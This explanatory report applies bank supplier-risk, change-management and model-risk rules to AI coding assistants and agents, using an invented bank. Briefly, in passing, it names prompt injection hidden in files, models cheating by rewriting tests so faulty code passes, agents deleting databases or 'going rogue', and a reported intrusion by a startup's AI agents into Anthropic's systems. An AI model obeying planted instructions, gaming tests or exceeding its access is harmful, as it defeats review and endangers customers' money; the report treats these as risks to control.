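# Applying bank third-party risk management to AI coding assistants and agents

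## Background on bank risk rules and AI coding tools

Third-party risk management is how a bank selects, contracts with, monitors and eventually leaves the outside companies it relies on. For decades those companies were mostly payment processors, call centres, software houses and, later, cloud providers. Banks now also buy AI tools that write software. A coding assistant suggests or edits code while a developer accepts or rejects each step. A coding agent plans and carries out a software task itself, running commands and using other tools.

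Change management and model risk management also apply to the purchase. Change management covers the reviews, tests and approvals that a software change passes before it reaches live systems, and a coding tool produces software changes. Model risk management covers how a bank tests, approves and monitors the quantitative models behind its decisions, and a coding tool runs on a large statistical model that the bank cannot inspect. Different departments usually run these two regimes and third-party risk management, and none of the three was designed for a product that falls under all of them.

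Larkmoor Bank is an invented example to make the controls easier to follow, and its numbers come from no real institution. It has 2,000 developers, who together make 1,000 code changes a day, or about 250,000 in a working year. It has bought a coding agent from one company, the tool vendor. The agent runs on an AI model from a second company, the model supplier, and a third company hosts the service in its cloud. Larkmoor has a contract only with the tool vendor, so the other two companies are its fourth parties, meaning suppliers of its supplier.

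### Why a bank answers for its suppliers

A bank lends out mostly its depositors' money, and its failure harms its customers, other banks and sometimes taxpayers. Governments therefore license banks and appoint supervisors for them. In the United States, three federal agencies do most of the supervision: the Federal Reserve, the central bank; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Officials called examiners inspect banks for these agencies.

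The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) states that using third parties "does not diminish or remove" a bank's responsibility to operate safely, soundly and within the law. If responsibility moved to the contractor along with the work, a bank could outsource its payments and leave examiners with very little to examine. Suppose Larkmoor's coding agent puts a fault into the program that calculates overdraft fees, and customers pay too much. Larkmoor is responsible for the overcharge, whether or not it can recover anything from the tool vendor.

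When circumstances warrant, an agency may also use its legal authority to examine operations that a third party performs on a bank's behalf, and the agencies advise banks to state this in the contract so that the supplier knows in advance. The agencies can take enforcement action over unsafe practices by either the bank or the third party. These powers apply more clearly to a payment processor than to a company that sells a tool the bank's own developers operate, because it is arguable whether that company is performing operations on the bank's behalf.

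Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks about AI in every routine examination. They ask questions including who governs it, what risks the vendors bring and whether the bank has a kill switch to shut a system off at once.

### The five stages of a supplier relationship

Before 2023, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC each had their own guidance on suppliers. The FDIC's dated from 2008, and the other two agencies' from 2013. The agencies replaced all of it with joint guidance, after a consultation that drew 82 comment letters. The joint guidance describes a five-stage life cycle for supplier relationships.

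Planning starts before the bank chooses a supplier. The bank works out the arrangement's purpose and cost, which systems and confidential information the supplier would have access to, and how to carry on if the work had to move elsewhere or come back in-house. Due diligence is the investigation of a particular candidate. The agencies list fourteen things to look into, including finances, insurance, security and the candidate's own subcontractors. When a supplier does not provide an answer, the agencies want the bank to record what it could not find out, and then to get the information another way, add its own controls or consider a different supplier.

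The next stage is the contract, for which the agencies list seventeen topics, including the right to audit, notice of security breaches, the use of subcontractors and the terms for ending the relationship. The bank then monitors the supplier for as long as the relationship lasts by reading its reports, meeting its people and testing the bank's own controls. At termination, the bank has to move the work, get its data back or get proof that it was destroyed, and close every connection the supplier had into the bank's systems.

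A bank should do all this more thoroughly where the risk is greater, and the agencies reserve the most rigorous treatment for relationships that support higher-risk activities, including critical ones. An activity may be critical if a supplier's failure to perform would expose the bank to significant risk, or if the activity has a significant impact on customers, finances or operations. Each bank decides which of its activities are critical, so the lists may differ. Coding tools are hard to classify. If Larkmoor lost its agent for a week, its developers could write code themselves, but code that the agent wrote last month may be moving customers' money today.

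### Change management and model risk management

Change management exists because changes to working systems tend to break them. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, began installing new trading code in stages. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and no second person checked the work. On 1 August, old code on that server began sending unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

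The process at a bank like Larkmoor runs roughly as follows. A developer opens a ticket that states what should change and why, then writes the change on a separate copy of the code. Automated tests run on the change, and a second developer reads it, asks for corrections and approves it. A release team, or a release program with its own rules, then puts the change into live systems at a set time, with a prepared way to reverse it. The bank records every step. The whole process follows the segregation of duties, which means that whoever makes a change may not approve it. This rule catches honest mistakes and stops a dishonest programmer from quietly adding a payment to his own account.

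These steps all assume that writing the change is the slow part. Yadav (2026), in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, argues that this is no longer true for payment systems, because AI lets people rewrite code faster than they can check its reliability. Yadav concludes that banks and processors need new methods of verification. This is an opinion piece, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible because a reviewer at Larkmoor doesn't read code any faster when AI wrote it.

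Model risk management has different origins from third-party risk management. A model in the traditional sense is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate the bank acts on, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a card payment is fraudulent. The model can be wrong, or it can be right but used for a purpose it does not suit. This has concerned regulators since at least 1997, when the OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring models. In its bulletin on the current US guidance, the OCC (2026) divides model risk management into model development and use, validation and monitoring, governance and controls, and vendor products.

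In practice, the people who build a model document its data and assumptions. Validators who did not help build it then look for faults, partly by comparing its past predictions with what happened. Someone with authority approves the model for a stated use, and the bank monitors its performance and retests it when it changes. A small bank with three simple models does not have to do everything a large bank does. In an April 2026 news release, the OCC (2026) described the practices as risk-based and commensurate with a bank's size, complexity and extent of model use.

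A coding agent's model sits oddly in this scheme. Its output is a program and not an estimate, the same request can produce a different program on the next attempt, and no later event plays the part that a default plays for a credit score. (The US agencies' revision of April 2026 leaves generative and agentic AI outside the guidance altogether.)

### The three lines of defence

Bankers divide the people who operate these controls into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk. At Larkmoor that is the engineering division, which wanted the coding agent, benefits from it and has to manage it day to day. The second line is the risk function, which writes the policies, challenges the engineers' assessment of the tool and can refuse to approve it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two did what they claim to have done. It reports to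 the board of directors so that it can criticise the other two lines.

US supervisors do not require this exact structure for managing supplier risk. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC accept that some banks spread the work across business lines, while others centralize it in compliance, information security, procurement or risk management. Either way, they look for periodic independent reviews, a board that holds management to account, and staff with the necessary expertise and authority. Coding tools may make the expectation about expertise harder to meet. At Larkmoor, the developers who use the agent all day understand it best, so most of the knowledge is in the first line, and the second line has to challenge something it knows largely from descriptions.

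### Rules and guidance

Some of what supervisors publish is law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a regulation that has applied to banks since January 2025. American banks also have binding rules, such as the duty to notify their supervisor of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours.

The three US agencies state in their 2023 guidance that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and imposes no new requirements. The text describes what they consider good practice, so a bank that manages its suppliers differently does not, at least formally, break any rule by doing so.

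But examiners review supplier risk as part of their ordinary work, and their findings affect the bank's supervisory rating. The agencies can also act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, a phrase so broad that examiners will naturally use the guidance to interpret it. Larkmoor can therefore depart from the guidance if it can persuade an examiner that its approach is as safe, though most banks would rather not have to make that case.

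*Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), a joint report by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups, draws on a roundtable of banks, technology companies and current and former officials. Participants said some examiners treated the guidance as a set of firm requirements, depending on the agency, the region or even the individual in charge. Although these are interested parties, they wanted to keep the guidance, and keep it detailed, because a bank can show it to a reluctant vendor as its authority for asking questions. Some preferred it to DORA, which they found too prescriptive, especially about subcontractors.

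Whether a document is guidance or a rule can be disputed. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance on model risk was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That Act covers what agencies must submit to Congress, so the finding did not turn the guidance into a statute for banks, but it suggests that the banks that had treated it as compulsory were right to do so.

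The newest US text has even weaker status. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's official term for AI since October 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework establishes no supervisory expectations for banks, though banks will still read it to see what examiners may look for. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and suggests that controls should increase with the consequences of a failure, not with the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. On that view, the most important thing to know about a coding tool is which systems and data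 it can access.

### How coding assistants and coding agents work

Suppose a Larkmoor developer has to fix a fault: standing orders that fall due on a public holiday go out a day late.

With a coding assistant, the developer opens a file in an editor and types a request or starts writing code. The assistant gathers context, usually the open file, some related files and perhaps search results from the rest of the code. It combines this context with the request into one long piece of text and sends it over the network to the tool vendor, whose service passes it to the model. The model returns new text, which the editor displays as a proposed edit. If the developer accepts, the edit goes into the file on the developer's own machine. The developer must then commit the change, or record it in the bank's shared code store, and it goes through change management before it reaches customers.

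A coding agent begins in the same way and then loops. Along with the request, the agent's software sends the model a list of actions the software can perform: read a file, search the code, edit a file, run a command. The model only produces text, and when part of that text has the right format, the software carries it out as an instruction. The first instruction might be a search for "holiday". The software runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which returns another instruction, perhaps to open the calendar file. After dozens of rounds, the agent has found the fault, edited three files, run the tests, seen one fail, corrected its edit and run them again. It then submits the change for review with a description of what it did.

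The model usually keeps no memory between rounds of this loop, so the software sends the accumulated record each time, and a file that the agent opened once may leave the bank repeatedly. The files sent may include configuration files that hold passwords, or test data that is actually real customer data somebody copied years ago.

The other feature is that an agent's permissions, rather than its task, determine what it can reach. An agent on a developer's laptop commonly works through the developer's own account. Even if it is only asked a question about standing orders, it can open anything the developer can open, and the commands it runs can change anything the developer can change, including a database if the account has access to one. Some vendors also offer agents that work in the vendor's cloud on a copy of the code, which keeps the agent off the laptop but puts the copy on someone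 else's machine.

| | Coding assistant | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can read | The open file, related files, sometimes an index of all the code | Any file, command output or web page that its permissions allow |
| Can change | Text in the editor, once the developer accepts it | Files directly, and through commands anything its account can alter |
| Can run | Ordinarily nothing | Tests, scripts, software installers, other tools |
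| Where a person decides | At each suggestion | When setting the task, at any permission prompt, and on reviewing the result |

Many tools fit both columns because they can work as an assistant or as an agent, and the difference may be one setting. Larkmoor could approve an assistant in spring, and an update could turn it into an agent by autumn without a new purchase.

### How far banks had adopted the tools by late 2026

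Much of the AI use that banks report is not for coding. S&P Global, the ratings and data company, analysed three years of earnings calls and investor presentations from about 550 banks and found that 43% reported using AI internally by the third quarter of 2025. Software development was one of several uses. In the company's survey data, 67% of financial firms in developed economies intended to deploy AI agents. *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, reported that just over half of banks had pilots under way by July 2026. Those pilots covered AI agents in general, and a pilot may involve only a dozen people.

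PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit. Supervisors apply the same principle to banks, which remain responsible for work they outsource. The Japanese bank MUFG built an in-house alternative to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. BNY, a New York bank, runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions on an internal platform, though these cover far more than programming.

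There is less evidence on results. Denis Roux, a Deutsche Bank executive, said in June 2026 that AI had cut some tasks from two years to three months (PYMNTS, *Deutsche Bank Points to Proven Returns on AI Investments*, 2026). These were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. Kell's *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (2026) reports that 87% of Citigroup employees have adopted Stylus, but this tool summarises, compares and translates documents, so the figure does not measure the use of coding tools.

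Suppliers want banks to go further. Anthropic's head of banking told a New York conference that the future lies in agents that operate autonomously alongside employees (Ni, *Stop prompting, start delegating*, 2026). Kell found that Bank of America, which has a technology budget of roughly $14 billion a year, has expanded its use of AI to help developers write code, but that its technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, has been more cautious about systems that act on their own. He thinks the rising number of incidents in which AI agents have gone rogue justifies his caution.

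## Finding the coding tools in use and ranking them by risk

A bank can manage only the suppliers it knows about, so the first control in third-party risk management is a complete inventory, or register, of supplier relationships, each ranked by risk. The bank uses the rank to decide how closely to examine each supplier. It might investigate a high-risk supplier in depth and review it every year, but review a low-risk one again only when its contract is up for renewal. Coding tools are harder to list because many reach developers without a purchase, and harder to rank because the same tool can be fairly harmless or quite dangerous depending on its settings.

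### What belongs on the list

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC describe a complete inventory of third-party relationships, and a periodic risk assessment of each one, as part of sound risk management. They define a relationship as any business arrangement between the bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise", even if no money changes hands. KPMG's client alert *Third-Party Risk Management* (2023) interprets this definition as covering the full range of third-party relationships. On that reading, a free coding extension belongs in Larkmoor's inventory if Larkmoor's developers rely on it. The agencies let each bank choose the form of its inventory and do not ask for an entry for every subcontractor.

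The EU's DORA is narrower but more detailed. A bank's "register of information" must include every contract for an ICT service, which is roughly any digital or data service that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, so caterers and law firms are left out. The bank fills in standard templates, which supervisors collect every year. If a service supports a critical or important function, the bank must also record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether the bank has an exit plan, and which subcontractors the service really depends on. The templates that the EU adopted in 2024 list nineteen types of service, and none of them is AI. A coding agent would probably be recorded as "software as a service", the same category as the software staff use to book holidays.

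Australia's standard on operational risk, CPS 230, has applied since July 2025 and requires the shortest list, because a bank must register only its material service providers. It must send the register to its regulator once a year. A provider is material if the bank relies on it for a critical operation or it exposes the bank to material operational risk. Providers of core technology services count as material unless the bank can justify leaving them out.

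Suppose Larkmoor had to satisfy all three. The tool vendor would go on the American list straight away. It would also go on the European list, but its model supplier and cloud company would appear there only if the coding agent supports a critical or important function. The Australian list might have no entry. So in Europe and Australia, the bank has to judge how important the tool is before it knows what to list, and ranking the tool too low also leaves the list incomplete.

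### How coding tools stay off the list

A bank typically builds its list of suppliers from purchases. When someone asks for a new supplier, the procurement department opens a file, and the risk function ranks the supplier before anyone signs a contract. This works well for a payment processor because nobody can start using one by accident.

A bank can miss an AI coding tool when a product it approved long ago acquires a new feature. Larkmoor has kept its code on a commercial platform for eight years, and its list describes the platform as code storage. The platform then adds a feature that writes code. There is no new contract, so nothing prompts the risk function to look again, although the bank's code may now be going to a model supplier that nobody investigated. RiskTemplate's *72% of Banks Don't Know Which Vendors Use AI* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells risk templates, points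 out that many vendors added AI after the customer signed and never formally amended the contract. A vendor may also give a wrong answer in good faith, because its developers connected the product to an AI model without telling the people who fill in questionnaires. The post recommends searching the last year of release notes for words like "smart" and "predictive", and reading the vendor's advertising, since companies like to promote AI to prospective customers and play it down to compliance departments. The post is partly a sales pitch, but this advice is easy to follow and test. The risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey similarly warns in *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late* that the direction vendors take with AI may catch banks unawares.

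Most code editors let developers add extensions, which are small programs from an online marketplace, in less than a minute. If an extension is free, there is no invoice for procurement to notice. It may still read every file the developer opens and send parts of them to a company Larkmoor has never heard of.

Personal accounts leave even less trace. A developer who finds the approved tool too slow can paste a faulty function into a chatbot through a private subscription and copy the answer back. The bank has no contract of its own with the chatbot's supplier, no administrator access to what the developer sent, and no control over how long the supplier keeps it. It is debatable whether this counts as a business arrangement of the bank's, even under the broad American definition, but either way the code has left the bank.

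Contractors' tools are the hardest to find. Larkmoor pays a software house to maintain its mortgage system, and the software house is on the list. If the software house's programmers start using a coding agent on their own machines, the agent's vendor becomes a fourth party with access to the mortgage system's code. Larkmoor still receives the finished code through the same channel, and nothing changes on its own computers.

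The bank can get closer to a complete list by comparing records that different departments already keep. Suppose Larkmoor's payment records show one AI coding tool, its laptop software inventory shows eleven extensions that send code to AI services, and its network logs show 140 developers connecting in one week to a chatbot for which the bank has no business account. Each record shows something the others miss, but none would show the contractor's agent. They might not show the new button on the code platform either, because its traffic goes to an address the bank has allowed for years. Larkmoor has to ask the supplier about each of these regularly.

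### How much banks know about their vendors' AI

The figure in the title of RiskTemplate's post comes from Ncontracts' *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* (2026), a survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The original finding is milder than the title. Ncontracts asked institutions whether they knew which of their vendors use AI or machine learning in their products or services. 72% were partially aware and another 16% had not assessed it, so at most 12% could have been fully aware.

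Confidence was low as well. No respondent felt extremely confident about managing AI-related vendor risk and 4% felt very confident, while 20% were not at all confident. Staffing may explain some of this, because 63% of the programmes had only one or two dedicated employees, and about half of all programmes covered 300 or more vendors. (The report gives 53% in its summary and 51% in its main text.)

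These numbers warrant caution. Ncontracts sells vendor-risk software, so it has an interest in the report's finding that institutions with such software do better in examinations than those with spreadsheets. Ncontracts (2026) had 173 respondents, according to the company's press release. More than half worked at institutions with between $1 billion and $10 billion in assets, few of which would have close to Larkmoor's 2,000 developers. Ncontracts also concludes that large organisations feel least confident, with 66% of those above 5,000 employees in the bottom two categories. But only about 7% of respondents, roughly a dozen people, came from organisations of that size, so two or three different answers would have changed the conclusion.

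The closest independent evidence comes from British regulators. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Tech Monitor, 118 firms responded, including banks, insurers and non-bank lenders. Three quarters of the firms already used AI, and a third of their uses came from third parties. Forty-six percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The incomplete understanding was largely due to third-party models.

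The regulators' question differs from the one Ncontracts asked, because a firm can know that a vendor uses AI without understanding how it works. Firms also cannot report on AI they have not noticed. Still, the regulators had no product to sell, and their result supports the same conclusion. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* adds that respondents expected embedded or "hidden" models and dependence on third parties to be among the risks that would increase most over three years. Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, wrote that the regulators' latest survey would close on 31 July, with results expected by the end of the year.

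The situation is probably worse for coding tools than the Ncontracts figure suggests, because the company asked about vendors, meaning suppliers that an institution already has on record. The answers would not cover a developer's free extension or private chatbot account.

### What the rank should measure

Banks have traditionally ranked suppliers by how much the bank spends on them, how sensitive the data they handle is, and whether they support a critical activity. These measures are sensible for a conventional service, because a bank that pays a call centre $20 million a year has usually handed over a lot of work and customer data.

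The ranking also has to be selective enough for the small teams that Ncontracts found to act on it. In its survey, 43% of institutions classed no more than 5% of their vendors as critical. For an institution with 300 vendors, that is still up to 15 relationships that need deep and continuing attention.

Suppose the bank scores Larkmoor's coding tool from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of the three measures. The tool costs $40 a month for each of 2,000 developers, or $960,000 a year. That is a middling sum for a bank of this size, so cost scores 2. The tool handles source code, which is confidential but is not supposed to contain customer records, so data sensitivity also scores 2. Developers could work without the tool for a week, so criticality scores 1. The average is 1.7, which gives the supplier a middle rank. The calculation does not account for whether the tool completes lines of code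 or releases whole programs to customers.

The OCC suggests a different basis in its November 2026 framework for examiners. A bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by the transfer of agency, meaning how far the bank has handed decisions and actions over to the software. Morrison Foerster lists more specific factors from the framework, including reversibility, data sensitivity, the scope of the tool's permissions and its connections with other systems. The framework also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system work and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

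The OCC writes about use cases, so a bank that follows its suggestion would change its criteria and also rank each use of a tool instead of each company on its supplier list. For each use, it would record what the tool is meant to do and not do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may access, and which actions it may take.

The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, but Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI, so Larkmoor can borrow the criteria and set its own ranks.

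### One supplier and three ranks

Larkmoor ranks risk as low, medium or high. The table ranks one product, from one vendor under one contract, in three settings. In each, the developers are working on the program that handles standing orders.

| Setting | What a fault could do | What the bank has handed over | Where a person decides | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | Put a wrong line into a file, which tests and review may still catch | The wording of a few lines | At each suggestion | Low |
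| Agent that proposes changes | Spread an error over many files, or damage whatever its commands can reach | The choice of files, commands and method | Before release, but not before every command | Medium |
| Agent that deploys changes | Send wrong payments within minutes | The decision to release | After the change is live, if someone notices | High |

Autocomplete ranks low for risk because a developer accepts each suggestion and a colleague reviews the result. Larkmoor still has to check the vendor's security, including where the code goes when the tool sends it out.

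The medium rank for the proposing agent may be too low. A second developer approves the finished code change, but the agent's commands take effect as it works, before that developer has seen anything. If the agent runs under an account that can alter a live database, Larkmoor should rank it high even though it cannot deploy code. To rank the agent accurately, the bank needs to know what that account is permitted to do.

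With the deploying agent, human oversight moves from in the loop to on the loop, and even then it may not prevent harm. Knight Capital's staff were at work the morning its faulty code ran, but they did not stop it in time. A change that is easy to reverse can also be riskier than it looks. Larkmoor could quickly restore the old version of the standing-order program, but it would still have to recover the money the new version had already sent to other banks.

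An agent that can deploy changes does not always need a high rank. If it could release changes only to the page that shows the staff canteen's menu, the worst outcome would be an incorrect menu, and a medium or even low rank would be enough. The ranking has to take into account both the agent's setting and the system it applies to.

The way the bank combines its scores also affects the ranking. Suppose Larkmoor adds the OCC's three criteria to its old form and gives the deploying agent a 3 on each, but nobody revises the original scores of 2, 2 and 1. The average of all six is 2.3, which rounds to medium. The moderate price and a criticality score from the day of purchase lower the average, even though the software can now move customers' money without anyone's approval. Larkmoor could avoid this by letting the consequences set a minimum rank that no other score can lower. That would give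 a team that may already be stretched a longer list of high-ranked uses.

The bank can investigate the vendor once and keep the results in one file, because the vendor's finances and security are the same in every setting. Larkmoor also needs a separate entry for each use and a trigger for a new ranking when a use changes. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework suggests assessing each use before deployment and again after material changes. When a change involves no purchase, the trigger can come from the person who changes the setting instead of from procurement. Larkmoor could bar its administrators from enabling any new ability to act, including one that arrives in a routine update, until the risk function has ranked the tool again.

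## Checking the vendor and writing the contract

Once Larkmoor has ranked the coding agent, it has to decide whether the tool vendor is fit to supply it, and on what terms. If the bank can't find something out during due diligence, it can still ask the vendor for a promise about it in the contract.

### The documents a vendor provides

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC want due diligence to fit the specific activity, and they do not accept past experience with a supplier as a substitute. Larkmoor therefore needs to vet the new code-writing feature on its code platform, even though the platform has stored code safely for eight years.

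Most of the evidence about a software vendor comes in a package of documents, usually centered on a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. In it, an independent accountant gives an opinion on how the vendor protects the systems that serve its customers. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and for a Type 2 report, also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Larkmoor should ask for a Type 2 report so it can see how the vendor limits its own staff's access to customers' code, whether it closes the accounts of people who leave, and which controls failed the accountant's tests.

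The scope of the report matters as much as the opinion. The vendor chooses which systems the accountant examines. The examination always covers security, but availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy are optional. The vendor may also use the carve-out method, which leaves its suppliers' controls out of the examination. A tool vendor that sends every request to another company's model can therefore have a clean report even though the accountant never examined the model supplier's controls. The agencies advise banks to consider whether a report's scope is relevant to the activity they are buying. Whatever the scope, the accountant does not assess whether the agent writes good code.

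For a penetration test, the vendor pays security specialists to attack its product, perhaps for two weeks, and customers usually receive a summary. Larkmoor can learn from the summary which serious weaknesses the testers found and whether the vendor fixed them. Larkmoor should also ask whether the testers attacked the agent itself or only the servers and the login page. A conventional test would not cover instructions that an attacker hides in a file or web page for an agent to read and carry out.

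A model supplier publishes a system card with a new model to describe tests of the model's abilities and of its dangerous or dishonest behaviour. The most useful results for a bank are how often the model obeyed hidden instructions and whether it cheated on programming tasks, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code would pass. But the supplier is describing its own product, and it may have tested the model in a different setup from the tool vendor's.

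Vendors also publish lists of subcontractors, largely because European privacy law requires companies to tell customers who else processes their personal data. A typical entry gives a name, a task and a country. Larkmoor can identify the model supplier and the cloud host from the list, but it usually can't tell which model handled a given request or who supplies the subcontractors. The agencies suggest also examining how the vendor selects and oversees its subcontractors and whether it relies on a single one for several activities.

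### What the documents leave out

Even with the whole package, Larkmoor would know very little about the model's training data. Suppliers tend to describe it in broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed material. The bank could not check whether the model was trained on code with known security faults, or on code whose licence requires anyone who reuses it to publish their own program.

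The documents also describe the product at a single point in time. The model supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name, and the tool vendor can start sending simple requests to a cheaper model. The Consumer Bankers Association and its three co-authors note that AI systems can be so opaque that even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply the information due diligence requires. The contract can require the vendor to announce changes, but Larkmoor would have to rely on its own testing to notice an unannounced one.

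The tool vendor's instructions are easier to overlook. Before a developer's request reaches the model, the vendor's software adds a long text known as a system prompt. It may specify when the model should ask for permission, which commands to avoid and whether to run the tests before it reports a task as finished. Suppose the vendor wants the agent to feel faster and changes "always run the full tests" to "run the tests that seem relevant". The model is the same and the system card is still accurate, but Larkmoor's developers now get less thoroughly tested code. Many vendors treat these instructions as a trade secret and revise them often.

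The agencies advise recording such gaps and compensating for them. Larkmoor could write "training data unknown" in its file and scan new code for passages copied from public projects. It could do less about the system prompt, apart from running the full tests itself on every change.

### Where the bank's rights end

Every request from a Larkmoor developer goes to the tool vendor's service, which runs on the cloud host's machines, and then to the model supplier. But Larkmoor has a contract only with the tool vendor.

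Suppose the vendor has promised that nobody will keep Larkmoor's code once the agent has answered, and the bank discovers that the model supplier keeps it for 30 days. Larkmoor can hold the vendor to its promise. But it would ordinarily have no contractual claim against the model supplier, so it could not inspect its servers or order it to delete anything. The vendor might be able to, depending on its contract with the model supplier, which Larkmoor has not seen.

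The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC consider it important to obtain information about a vendor's contracts with its subcontractors. Banks at the roundtable behind the trade report told the Consumer Bankers Association that this is hard, and that in some cases a bank would face legal hurdles in even asking to review those contracts. The usual substitute is a flow-down clause, in which the vendor agrees to impose the bank's conditions on its subcontractors. That works only if the subcontractors agree, and a small tool vendor may have even less influence over a large supplier of AI models than Larkmoor would.

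The trade groups want the agencies to confirm that a bank's duties extend only to companies it has a contract with. The bank would check that its vendor supervises subcontractors properly, but would not vet or audit them itself. This is sensible for most supply chains, since a bank with 300 vendors could hardly audit the suppliers of each. Coding tools are an exception because a subcontractor's model writes most of the code. If Larkmoor examines only how the tool vendor manages its suppliers, it will learn little about that model.

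Larkmoor could shorten the chain by buying its agent directly from a model supplier. Some tools can also call a model through the customer's own cloud account. The bank then has a contract with the cloud company. It has probably already negotiated that contract and audited the company, although the company that built the model may still be one step further down the chain.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's systems

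In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered internal systems at Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code. Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Washington Post, gives both companies' accounts. Cathedral says the agents got in after running for less than twelve hours, through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

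Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited internal information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said that its source code, model weights (the numbers that make up the model) and users' conversations with the model were not compromised. It also said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

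Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, adds that the exposed data included some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said that Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws, while Cathedral said that it had followed research standards.

They do agree that the way in was third-party software. For a bank whose tool vendor uses Anthropic's model, Anthropic is a fourth party and the makers of that software are fifth parties. Ordinary due diligence would probably not have found the weakness. A software company's SOC 2 report normally covers the systems that deliver its product. A bank reading a list of subcontractors looks for companies that handle the bank's code, and sales and personnel software shouldn't handle that code.

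Neither account suggests that a customer's code leaked, but contact details and internal messages would help a criminal pose as the supplier's support staff and ask a bank's developers for a password. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at Cognition, an AI coding company that competes with Anthropic, did not blame Anthropic alone. He called the connection of third-party applications to corporate systems an enormous problem for everyone.

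### The terms that matter for a coding tool

Larkmoor's contract should first settle what the vendor may do with the bank's code. A ban on training models on it needs to cover everything the agent sends, including command output and developers' comments on the agent's answers, and to bind the model supplier too. In October 2025, New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, advised firms to consider a clause on whether a supplier may train AI models on the firm's data.

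The contract needs a separate clause on retention, because a company can agree not to train on code and still store it. Model suppliers have often kept requests for some weeks to investigate misuse, but a bank wants them to keep nothing. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system with which Anthropic tries to meet both needs by combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. A bank that buys such a service should ask what the monitoring records when it flags a request, since that record could contain the bank's code.

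The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC suggest that a contract specify which audit reports the bank will receive and how often, and say that it may also reserve the bank's right to send its own auditors. For a coding agent, Larkmoor would gain more from a right to the vendor's records than from visiting a data centre, which would teach it very little. The records would show which model version answered each request, which system prompt was in use and which of the vendor's employees opened the bank's files.

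The agencies wrote their list of contract topics before coding agents were common, and it does not include model changes by name. The nearest item is notice of significant strategic or operational changes. Larkmoor might ask for 30 days' notice before the vendor switches to a new model, and the option to stay on the old one for a few months. The bank also needs to know about changes to the system prompt, especially those that affect what the agent can do or when it must ask permission. A vendor that edits its system prompt every week will not agree to announce each edit, but it might agree to announce those.

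Incident clauses usually cover stolen data, but a bank using a coding agent also needs to hear about faults in the agent's behaviour. If an error in the vendor's software causes another customer's agent to delete a database, Larkmoor would want the vendor to tell it that day, while it can still switch off the feature. The vendor's deadline should also leave an American bank enough time to notify its supervisor within the required 36 hours.

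The vendor should tell Larkmoor before changing its model supplier, and Larkmoor should be able to object. The agencies also suggest a right to end the contract without penalty if subcontracting breaches its terms.

The agencies ask whether a limit on liability is proportionate to the bank's possible loss. Larkmoor pays $960,000 a year for its agent, and suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. Suppose a fault in agent-written code overcharges 300,000 customers by $20 each. Larkmoor would have to refund $6 million and could recover at most 16%. It would probably recover nothing, because vendors do not normally guarantee that generated code is correct, and one of Larkmoor's own developers approved the change. In practice, the bank bears this risk and has to control it through its own reviews and tests.

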